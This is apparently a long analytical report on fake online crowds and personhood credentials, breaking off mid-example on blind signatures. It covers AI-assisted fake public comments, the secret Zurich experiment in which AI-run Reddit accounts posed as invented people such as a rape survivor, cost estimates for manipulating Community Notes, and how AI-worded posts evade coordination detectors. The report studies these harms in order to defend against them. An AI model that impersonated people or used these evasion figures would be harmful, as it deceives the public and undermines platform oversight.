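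TikTok's *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025) reports that the company followed up more than 90 leads from its own staff and outsiders, and broke up five networks with at least 7,593 accounts in August and September. It doesn't name InfoLider, so it's unclear whether those networks included the paid posters. The networks averaged about 1,500 accounts each, and unless they had as many people as accounts, a per-person cap would have hurt them far more than it would have hurt InfoLider.

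These methods worked even when a real person had written a post, because they relied on what groups of accounts did together. But they were slow and patchy. Moldovan authorities sent platforms around 1,000 removal requests during the campaign, and ODIHR found that the platforms didn't act on most of them. When the platforms did act, they were often too late to limit the spread. Neither the authorities nor the platforms explained their decisions publicly, so it is hard to tell how many requests the platforms ignored and how many they had good reason to reject.

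New networks soon appeared. Moldpres' *CCSCD findings* reports on 119 TikTok accounts that became active just after the election and drew about 50 million views by December. In April 2026 the government center found 175 more accounts on Facebook, which removed them. Nobody has shown that the same people ran them all, but TikTok says it removed more than 40,000 accounts worldwide in 2025 that had links to networks it had already broken up. A personhood check could have helped, because blocking a recruit's nullifier would have forced the coordinators to find a new person for every account they replaced.

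## Public comments sent in real residents' names

A lobbying campaign in Southern California sent more than 20,000 emails under the names of local residents to the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the agency responsible for air quality in and around Los Angeles. The emails opposed two rules meant to reduce pollution from gas heaters. At least three of the residents said they knew nothing about the emails. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five in June 2025.

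The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, though people could still have bought gas models. Most items on the agency's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but he didn't tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

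It is hard to know whether the emails changed the outcome. Evan George, who watched the meeting, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. But the board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against the rules.

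### How a comment platform works

A campaign on such a platform begins with a list of people to contact. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that it had approached more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If that figure is right, about one in 25 agreed to send a message. The platform invites each person to take part and gives those who accept a draft. Older campaigns gave everyone the same form letter, but CiviClick advertises "artificial intelligence message assistance" for writing custom letters, which can make every email different. The platform then sends the email in the resident's name. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency received multiple messages from a single CiviClick address, presented as if from different people.

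Residents consent when they read the invitation and agree to send a message. A contractor can skip that step and copy names from the list straight into comments. The invitation can also mislead people. Opponents of the South Coast rules wrongly called them a "ban" on gas appliances, according to Legal Planet, so a resident could have sincerely objected to something nobody had proposed. And if software rewrites the draft after the resident agrees, the email may contain claims the resident has never seen.

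The agency can't observe any of these steps. It receives a name and a text, while any record that the resident agreed stays with the platform. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. A well-run campaign might meet its targets early, but a guaranteed number gives a contractor a reason to invent names if too few people agree.

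### Five replies out of 172

The agency's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on comments and asked whether they had sent them or authorized someone else to. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had no knowledge of one. If those three were right, someone had used their names without consent, which the first section defines as hijacking.

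The replies don't show how common this was. Since 167 people didn't answer, the number of those contacted who knew nothing about their comments could be anywhere from three to 170, or from under 2% to almost 99%. Even if the five who replied had been a random sample of all the commenters, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because people angry about the misuse of their name have more reason to reply than people who once clicked a link, though some who clicked may have forgotten. Others may have ignored an unexpected message about their emails because they thought it was a scam.

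The agency told Takemura that it couldn't conclude anything definitive about the whole batch, but others have been less careful. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that followed the case, quotes a coalition of local governments as writing that "many" people had disowned their comments, though the coalition was apparently describing the same three replies.

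Other oddities are hard to interpret. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. This suggests that nobody read the email carefully before it went out, but a resident who agreed with the campaign might not have read it either. The emails also shared a sending address, but the platform would send them from that address whether or not the residents had consented.

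Clevinger has denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. Whether CiviClick used AI is a separate question from whether residents consented, because someone can put a stolen name on a form letter without AI, and a resident can approve a letter that AI wrote. Klink said CiviClick had informed residents about costly rules that the agency had explained poorly, and had made it easy for them to contact the board.

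In Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, advocates asked prosecutors to find out who had funded the emails and whose names the email campaign had used without consent. They also publicized a search tool, built from the agency's records, that lets residents look for comments in their names and report any they didn't send. Such reports could raise the minimum number of cases above three, but they can't give a rate, because people who sent a comment have no reason to report it. Twenty-two state and local officials later joined the call for an investigation. In March 2026 Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun, and the Assembly committee's June account of the case doesn't mention one.

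### North Carolina and the Bay Area

CiviClick had faced a similar complaint in North Carolina in 2025, over emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to constituents who appeared to have written the emails and learned that those people hadn't sent them. Checking by reply is easier with a few dozen emails than with 20,000.

A coalition organized by the Bay Area Council, a business group, used a rival platform, Speak4, to send emails opposing air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. "This was forged," one of them said. "I never wrote the letter." The Sierra Club supported the rules in both California cases, but these denials came from named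 or traceable residents whom reporters contacted independently.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, puts the number of letters sent this way at 85 or more. The agency's staff noted the local opposition and recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Lobbying disclosures show that Chevron gave about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, of which it is a member, in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't answer when Green asked what the money was for. The payment is weak evidence of who paid for the disputed emails, because Takemura dates them to 2025, before the payment was made.

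### Eighteen million fake comments to the FCC

The same methods appeared on a national scale in the 2017 debate over net neutrality. Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal them, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

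About 8.5 million of the fakes, slightly less than half, supported the repeal and came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. These used real people's names without their consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Most of the others opposed the repeal and used invented names. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software, and investigators couldn't find the source of another 1.6 million.

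The industry campaign hired six lead generators, marketing firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to recruit consenting supporters with rewards such as gift cards. The firms made up the responses instead. Even the original plan would have been close to rental, since some people would have lent their names for the reward and not the cause. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes how one advertising company, at the end of a chain of subcontractors, claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. The company had copied about 1.4 million of their names and contact details from breached data posted online in 2016. Most of the rest came from lists it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding.

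The company had also fabricated nearly all its consent records in at least three other campaigns. An agency therefore can't rely on a contractor's records as proof that people agreed. An investigator would have to compare those records with evidence harder to fake, or ask the people themselves.

The industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that another three agreed to pay $615,000. Investigators said the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs but found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. The FCC repealed the rules despite concerns about the comments.

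Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argued that investigators detected this scheme because it was relatively crude. Language models can now word each comment differently, so analysts can no longer rely on copied phrases. Asking the supposed authors whether they sent the comments can still expose the fraud, however well the comments are written. This produced the strongest evidence in both California cases.

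### When the residents know what they are sending

In Britain, a service called Objector helps people oppose planning applications near their homes. According to a Guardian report quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, its software scans an application for grounds to object and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It then writes objection letters, speeches for planning committees and videos aimed at councillors. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, designed Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque.

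A person who uses Objector knows about the objection and wants to send it. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* also describes a British service that automatically sends a citizen's objection to every project under review. Using this service is closer to delegating to an agent, because the person supplies a general view and the software decides what to say about each case.

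### What a check at submission would change

The South Coast agency is considering human verification for every comment, and Nastri has also mentioned a secure online portal. The agency could check whether a name and address belong to a real resident, but the names copied from the data breach would often pass. South Korea's real-name rule had the same weakness. A personhood credential would be much harder to use without its owner, and its nullifier would let the agency accept only one comment per person on each proposal.

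| Comments | Name and address check | One comment per personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 million from one student, under invented names | Would block most | Would block all but one |
| 8.5 million under real people's names, without consent | Would let many through | Would block nearly all |
| South Coast emails that residents didn't know about | Would let many through | Would block nearly all |
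| South Coast emails that residents agreed to | Would let them through | Would let them through if residents completed the check |
| A British resident's AI-written objection | Would let it through | Would let it through |

The credential works better here than in the Moldovan case because the marketing firms had people's details but not their cooperation. To submit the same 8.5 million comments, the broadband campaign would have needed millions of people to take part. At $10 each, the hypothetical rental price used earlier, that would have cost $85 million instead of $4.2 million.

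The price of verified comments protects local agencies less because they receive so few comments. At $10 each, 20,000 verified comments would cost $200,000, while 85 would cost $850. A company with a refinery or gas network at stake could easily afford either amount, and it could probably find 85 willing employees or customers without paying anyone.

A platform could also ask residents to verify themselves once and then submit whatever comments it liked in their names, unless the agency required signed proof of authorization for each one.

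Every check discourages some honest people too. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, says online comments bring in people who have caregiving duties, shift work or disabilities. Hickler prefers small checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, but these wouldn't have stopped any of the campaigns above. Some commenters also have good reason to stay anonymous. California's open-meeting law lets people speak under an alias, so an agency that demanded names would take away an existing right. A personhood credential could preserve that right, but the agency would also want to know whether the commenter lived in its area.

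### Are sincere machine-written comments manipulation?

If every one of the 20,000 South Coast emails came from a resident who had read the invitation, disliked the rules and agreed to send a message, then the board heard the real views of 20,000 people. This is the best defense of the campaign. Advocacy groups have long sent form letters and petitions, and nobody expects a petition's signers to have written it. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the Assembly committee that bulk emails in the thousands or even millions can be quite legitimate.

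AI can also make participation fairer. A developer can pay consultants to argue its case, while the Georges spent hundreds of hours learning how to argue theirs. A resident who writes poorly, speaks little English or has a disability may have a sound objection but no practical way to present it so that officials will take it seriously. If a building would break planning policy, the council needs to know, even if it learns this from a letter written by AI.

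One objection to such campaigns is that they make it harder for officials to infer from the number of comments how much residents care. Someone who spends an evening on a letter probably cares more than someone who taps a button. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on some effort, because effort shows that people care. If AI makes the effort zero, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

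At almost no effort, the number of comments mostly measures how many people a campaign contacted. If a campaign contacts *M* people and a share *q* of them agree to send a message, the agency receives

*C* = *M* × *q*

comments. With half a million contacts and a share of 4%, *C* is 20,000. A sponsor who can pay to reach a million similar people gets 40,000, although nobody's opinion has changed. The share isn't representative either, because campaigns choose whom to contact. Klink said CiviClick knew which local people would respond to the message. Even 20,000 sincere objectors would be only about one in 850 of the district's residents, and their emails don't show what the others thought.

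Varied wording makes it harder for officials to see that comments came from one campaign. A board that receives twenty thousand copies of a form letter can treat them as a petition. If the letters are all different, they can give the false impression that twenty thousand people each worked out their own reasons, even if every signature is honest.

The defense is persuasive for the individual resident, who has done nothing wrong by accepting help, but not for an organizer who varies the wording to hide a common source. A campaign could avoid the deception by telling the board that a named sponsor had invited half a million people to write, that 20,000 had agreed, and that software had drafted the emails. The board could then give the emails the weight it gives a petition of that size. A personhood check would make the count of 20,000 people more reliable, but it wouldn't reveal the sponsor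 or the half million invitations.

### California's new law

California adopted part of this distinction in SB 1159, a law that Cabaldon wrote. Both chambers passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The law bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person has contacted a government agency, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). But it lets people use AI for their own participation if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) makes the law sound stricter by saying it clarifies that comments at local government meetings must come from real people, not AI bots.

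This works somewhat like a per-person cap without a fixed number. It could apply to someone whose agent objects to every project in the state, but 20,000 residents who each send one AI-written email would be well within the limit. The ban on false representation covers only AI, so a firm that used ordinary software to put stolen names on a form letter, much as the FCC's commenters did, would have to be prosecuted under another law. In a similar future case, a denial like Clevinger's that CiviClick used AI would therefore matter a great deal.

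Agencies may also use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The Assembly committee describes these tools as identifying audio, images and video, so they may not help with emails. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, warned that officials would have to ask members of the public whether they had used AI, and might wrongly dismiss a real person's comment. Even a reliable text detector would flag a disabled resident's AI-assisted letter and miss one that a marketing firm's employee had typed under a stolen name.

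## What a few AI-run accounts achieved on Reddit, and research on coordinated accounts

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. The team usually sent each person just one reply, whereas the lobbying campaign in Southern California relied on the number of emails it sent. In the team's draft results, the most successful replies had about six times the success rate of ordinary comments. Limiting how many accounts each person can have does little to stop an operator who needs only a few accounts.

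### How the experiment worked

People post an opinion on r/changemyview and ask others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view, even partly. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), measures persuasion by the share of comments that received a delta.

Software discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In every condition, the system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

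| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, guessed from past activity | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community Aligned | The post, plus training on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users, for comparison | | 3% | 2–3% |

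The team tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 were shadow-banned, which hid their posts from other users, and 13 stayed active, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Ho gives a total of about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The public archive studied by Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) in *How Far Did They Go?* contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. These totals work out to 13 to 15 comments a day, or about one for each account that stayed active.

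The accounts often posed as invented people. One claimed to be a rape survivor, and another a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive, and it found first-person identity claims in 43% of comments. As with the invented Moldovan profiles, a personhood check would not have tested any of these claims.

### Why the team withheld the results

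The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said that the forum banned undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" authorized by the university's ethics committee to personalized ones without consulting it again. The researchers replied that the study could work only if people were unaware of it.

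The committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it told the moderators that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. Then Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, and two days later a university spokeswoman said the researchers had decided not to publish. The moderators had asked for this because they feared publication would encourage others to experiment on people without consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy of the draft that the site had downloaded.

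### What the comparison with people can't show

The 3% figure for ordinary users may overstate the AI's advantage, because the team didn't randomly assign some posts to human writers. The baseline includes hurried human replies, while every AI comment had been chosen over 15 alternatives. The draft also compares the AI with a tougher group, individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized AI had a higher success rate than 99% of them, and than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Still, those people chose which posts to answer, and the AI answered only posts that needed no recent knowledge.

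The team dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because the users who wrote them had deleted them. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate is too high. Assuming the three conditions were equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas, a rate of 15%. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. The human figure might also fall if it included deleted posts.

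A delta shows that the poster publicly conceded something, but the change of mind may have been small or temporary. People who ask strangers to change their minds may also be easier to persuade than people scrolling past a political video. The one-point gap between the personalized and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the experiment provides no real evidence that tailoring helped.

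The AI accounts hardly ever appeared together, which is the experiment's most important gap for a study of fake crowds. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so nearly every poster encountered only one AI account. The experiment therefore can't show whether five accounts that agree with one another persuade more people than one account does.

### The number of accounts and what each can do

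An operator's influence depends both on how many accounts it has and on how much each one achieves. In the simplest model, *A* accounts each post *c* comments a day, and each comment changes a mind with probability *p*. The operator then changes

*A* × *c* × *p*

minds a day. With 13 accounts, about one comment each and a success rate of 15%, that comes to roughly two.

A per-person cap limits only *A*. An operator can compensate by raising *c*. A single account posting 14 comments a day would have matched the whole Zurich operation, and the limit of 20 messages a day that *Trollthrottle* tested would have allowed it. A better language model raises *p*, which a cap doesn't affect either.

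A cap would still have made it harder to replace accounts. The team could continue after losing 21 accounts because it had others. If each account had required a different verified person, the team would have needed 34 people to end up with 13 accounts.

The sockpuppet study described in the first section gives an idea of how much a cap could reduce *A* among ordinary users. If each of its 1,623 groups had one owner, a cap of one would have removed 2,033 of the 3,656 accounts, or 56%. A cap of two would have removed 410, or 11%.

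The model assumes that comments don't affect each other, so it leaves out the main reason to fake a crowd. If a second account makes the first one more persuasive or visible, *p* grows with *A*, and a cap has a larger effect than the model predicts.

### Whether a chorus is more persuasive

Schroeder and colleagues, whose paper on malicious AI swarms appeared in *Science* in 2026, expect the appearance of consensus to be powerful. They argue that people update their opinions based on what their peers seem to think, more than on evidence. A swarm could create the illusion that a majority agrees by posting the same message in many communities, in different words and from apparently unrelated people. They report no experiment of their own on this. They describe the harms as conditional and say that platform design could weaken them, so their account is a forecast with a plausible mechanism.

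Part of the mechanism is statistical. A crowd's average judgment is often good because individual errors cancel out, but this works only if people make different errors. If *n* judgments have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. With no correlation, a hundred people count as a hundred. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about nine. A hundred accounts that all repeat their operator's view have a correlation of 1 and count as one. A reader who takes them for independent people will give their agreement far too much weight.

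The best-known large operation was a network of human-operated Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election campaign. The accounts mostly failed to reach a wide audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the network's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures wouldn't capture, and that AI could remove some of the limits on human staff. But having more accounts doesn't automatically widen their audience.

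*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The Zurich accounts did not meet this definition because people reviewed their comments and the accounts rarely appeared in the same thread. The paper's scale extends to swarms that revise their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks.

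Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can coordinate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research in which AI agents, without direct human control, reproduced patterns seen in real information campaigns. This makes the forecast more technically credible, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting crowd would change readers' minds.

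### When a few ratings decide what everyone sees

Numbers matter most clearly where software counts them. On X, contributors can attach a corrective note to a misleading post, and other contributors rate it. The system, Community Notes, is meant to publish only notes that people with different views find helpful. Its core algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

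Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is the rater's general generosity. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is large when the rater and the note share a viewpoint, so it accounts for praise from people who would be expected to agree. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's own helpfulness. To appear, a note generally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and must pass several other checks. A thousand raters from one political camp may therefore do less to get a note shown than a few dozen from both.

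To rate notes on X, an account needs, among other things, a phone number from a trusted carrier, which is a weak personhood check. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used simulations with real rating data to estimate how many ratings a coordinated group would need to fake agreement across viewpoints. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten added ratings per note could push 7.0% to 10.7% over the threshold, depending on the range of viewpoints the accounts could imitate. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27% to 32%.

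The researchers put the cost at about $30.50 per note: $30 for ten phone plans at $3 a month, and 50 cents for ten ratings at five cents each. The estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes and can discard their ratings, so someone who reused the same ten accounts would become easier to spot. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

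Hiding a note is easier than publishing one. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) rebuilt the core algorithm and simulated coordinated ratings from established accounts on 10,000 pending notes and 10,000 published ones.

| Coordinated accounts | Pending notes they could get published | Published notes they could get removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| Up to 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |

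The asymmetry probably arises because many published notes barely qualify. In Laprevotte's version of the algorithm, the median *i*ₙ of notes that X published was 0.416, just above the threshold. This version only approximates X's algorithm, and the test leaves out X's other safeguards, so these percentages don't describe the live system. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes published earlier. In the simulation, combining this rule with X's algorithm cut the share of notes that one account could remove to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could get published to 17.7%.

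Suppressing a whole category of notes takes many more people. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters were honest except that they marked down helpful notes with a particular political leaning. When these bad raters made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note they targeted and left the others almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to political leaning, as few as 5% bad raters could be enough to block nearly all the targeted notes.

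The simulation reduces politics to a single left-to-right scale, and even with no bad raters it blocked 30–40% of helpful notes in its baseline condition. But it still indicates how many bad raters an attack would need. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so reaching 5% would take more than 57,000. Suppression on this scale would also be visible, because the share of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20% to 1% in the simulation.

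Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an advisory opinion on expanding the system to other countries, raises the concern that coordinated disinformation networks could abuse it.

### Choosing the raters at random

A per-person cap would do little to protect an individual note, because an operator who needs ten ratings can find ten people. At the hypothetical rental price of $10 used earlier, ten verified raters would cost $100, which is more than $30.50 but would hardly deter a company or government that wants a correction removed.

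X now uses a defense that makes the cap more useful. X asks a sample of contributors to rate notes they didn't choose, then recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note doesn't appear. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of raters for a note, an operator would need a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number selected. The cost would rise from about $30 to about $3,000 with phone numbers, or from $100 to $10,000 with credentials rented at $10 each.

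The cap and random selection depend on each other. If there is no cap, an operator can fill the pool with accounts until enough of them are selected, and a cap alone still lets ten determined people converge on one note. Together, the two measures force the operator to recruit a thousand people to influence a decision that ten could otherwise have swung. The defense works against false publication, but Laprevotte's results suggest that removal is the easier attack.

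### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms look for coordination by comparing accounts. The central assumption, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of the field, is that genuine users behave at least somewhat differently from one another. A typical method records which links, hashtags, phrases or targets each account uses and when it posts. It then connects pairs of accounts that overlap more than chance would explain and looks for tightly connected groups.

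For example, suppose two unrelated accounts each share 50 links from a pool of 100,000 equally popular ones. On average they will have

50 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.025

links in common. Ten shared links would be very strong evidence that something connects them. In reality, thousands of people share the same popular article on the same day, so a good method has to give more weight to rare links. Even then, *Optimal and heuristic strategies* warns that independent users can fall into step without any plan, and the pattern alone doesn't reveal whether anyone directed them. A protest movement and a paid campaign can both produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

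Identical misspelled hashtags exposed the Moldovan network. Language models make such mistakes less likely because they can word every post differently. *TeleTwin* (2026), which builds a simulation of Telegram for testing detectors, notes that most existing detection methods rely on surface overlap such as identical links, copied text or close timing. It cites an earlier simulation in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate against AI-driven accounts. Detectors of AI-written text don't solve this problem, because they examine one message at a time and are unreliable on short posts in several languages.

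Some researchers are therefore looking for signals that don't depend on accounts posting the same sentences. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) compares the meaning and rhetorical structure of posts across platforms, and calls for human review because false alarms could affect legitimate debate. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examines how accounts' behavior changes over time. It tests this method on 32 influence campaigns and a set of AI-run accounts, and compares it with methods based on shared retweets, hashtags and timing.

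The Zurich experiment accidentally tested whether AI-run accounts would be detected on a live platform. According to the team's draft, forum users never raised concerns that its comments were AI-generated. Reddit did better, since most of the accounts lost visibility within two weeks. The other 13 kept posting until the experiment ended. The moderators say only that Reddit removed accounts for violating its terms of service, so it isn't clear whether Reddit detected AI text, links between the accounts or something else.

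Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to adapt to any detector, so they see detection as making campaigns more expensive rather than preventing them. Blocking the nullifiers of a group that a platform had caught would make campaigns more expensive still. Schroeder and colleagues call proof of humanity "no panacea", partly because others can hijack verified accounts, and suggest reverifying people periodically.

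### Faked numbers or persistent voices

If influence comes mainly from faked numbers, per-person caps are the most important defense. The clearest support for this view is Community Notes, where adding a few accounts changes what millions of people may see. Druking's group exploited the same weakness when it pushed comments up Naver's rankings. Adler and colleagues similarly predicted that disinformation from a single account would not spread easily unless other accounts amplified it.

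The rival view is that influence comes from persistence, tailoring and reach. The Zurich results partly support this, since single replies from accounts with no visible allies won deltas at a high rate. The evidence on tailoring is mixed. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* describes a study of online debates in which GPT-4, when it had personal details about its opponents, was much better than human debaters at shifting their views. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomized trial in which the AI's advantage shrank without that information. On Reddit, however, generic replies did about as well as personalized ones. The claim about persistence is mostly a forecast, based on an agent's ability to stay in a community for months without tiring. The Russian operation of 2016 shows that a large network may have little reach, and so accomplish little, if the same few people see most of its posts.

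The two views apply to different parts of a platform. A cap is most valuable where the number of accounts determines what people see, such as in ratings, polls and lists of popular comments. It matters much less in a conversation, where one articulate account can answer everyone who posts. Many campaigns use some accounts to make an argument and others to like it, and a cap would mainly weaken the second group.

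The case for caps is still weakest on how much apparent agreement adds to a good argument. An experiment could measure this by showing volunteers the same AI-written argument with one, five or twenty accounts supporting it. If twenty accounts persuaded hardly more people than one, caps would protect rankings but do little to protect readers' opinions.

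## The EU identity wallet and designs that limit what a renter can sell

A cap on likes or ratings requires a reliable way to count people. World does this with iris scans, but only a tiny share of the world's population has enrolled. The European Union, which has roughly 450 million people, is about to introduce a state-backed alternative. EU law requires every member state to provide a European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that holds a person's official identity on their own device, by the end of December 2026. The wallet is free and optional.

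The *Architecture and Reference Framework*, the European Commission's technical plan for the wallet, lists its main uses as identifying oneself to public and private services, showing documents such as a driving license, signing contracts, and logging in under a pseudonym. The important part for a personhood check is the person identification data (PID), a record that the state signs and places in the wallet. EU rules require each PID to be unique within its member state.

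*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the PID to show websites that there is a person behind a visitor. The state has already done the hardest part of a personhood check, enrolling each person only once. World had to build its own scanning devices, and Idena had to test its members every few weeks. A Commission discussion paper that Porcelli cites also states that proof of holding a PID would be enough to indicate that a user is human, if a rate limit prevents re-use. PIDs are unique only within a member state, however, so someone who obtained them from two countries could count twice.

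If websites asked every visitor for a PID, they could track people from one site to another by comparing the signed records, which look the same each time. Every small forum that asked would also have to register, because rules that apply from December 24, 2026 allow only registered organizations to request data from a wallet.

### Pseudonyms with a limit

Wallets must also be able to generate a pseudonym for a single service. The current design uses passkeys, the login keys that many phones already create for websites. A passkey lets a site recognize a returning user, but doesn't show that the user has only one account there.

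The Commission has discussed a stricter version, a rate-limited pseudonym, as a defense against troll farms. It would limit each person to a set number of identities per service. Porcelli reports that the limit is still a requirement in a September 2026 update of that discussion, which describes it as necessary in the long run, but that the current design doesn't support it.

Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe how it could work. The wallet holds a secret random value *s*, and the state signs a sealed version of it as part of the person's credential. For a site named *v*, the wallet computes

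N = F(*s*, *v*, *i*)

This is the nullifier from the first section with a counter, *i*, added. If a site allows two accounts per person, it accepts a code only if the wallet can prove that *i* is 1 or 2. Someone who tries to open a third account has to repeat an earlier code, which the site will recognize. The codes for *i* = 1 and *i* = 2 look unrelated, so the site can't tell that the two accounts have the same owner, even if it pools its records with the state's.

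The limit holds only if the state accepts a single *s* from each person and requires the same *s* when they replace their phone. A second *s* would give them a second full set of accounts.

### One wallet check, many visits

Porcelli's design tries to avoid waiting for these pseudonyms. An issuer registers with the authorities and deals with people's wallets, while websites deal only with tokens the issuer has signed. The EU's age-verification system already works similarly. A provider gives people batches of proofs of age, and the sites that check them don't have to register.

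The person's browser requests new tokens from the issuer once per period. The issuer requests proof that the wallet holds a valid PID, without revealing a name or any other detail, and the pseudonym the wallet uses with this issuer. The issuer records the pseudonym and the number of token requests made under it, then signs a fixed number, *k*, of tokens.

The signatures are blind, which means that the issuer signs each token without seeing it. The browser chooses a random number as the token and disguises it before sending it. In a toy version of the method, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. The issuer publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Suppose the token is 2 and the browser disguises it with the number 5:

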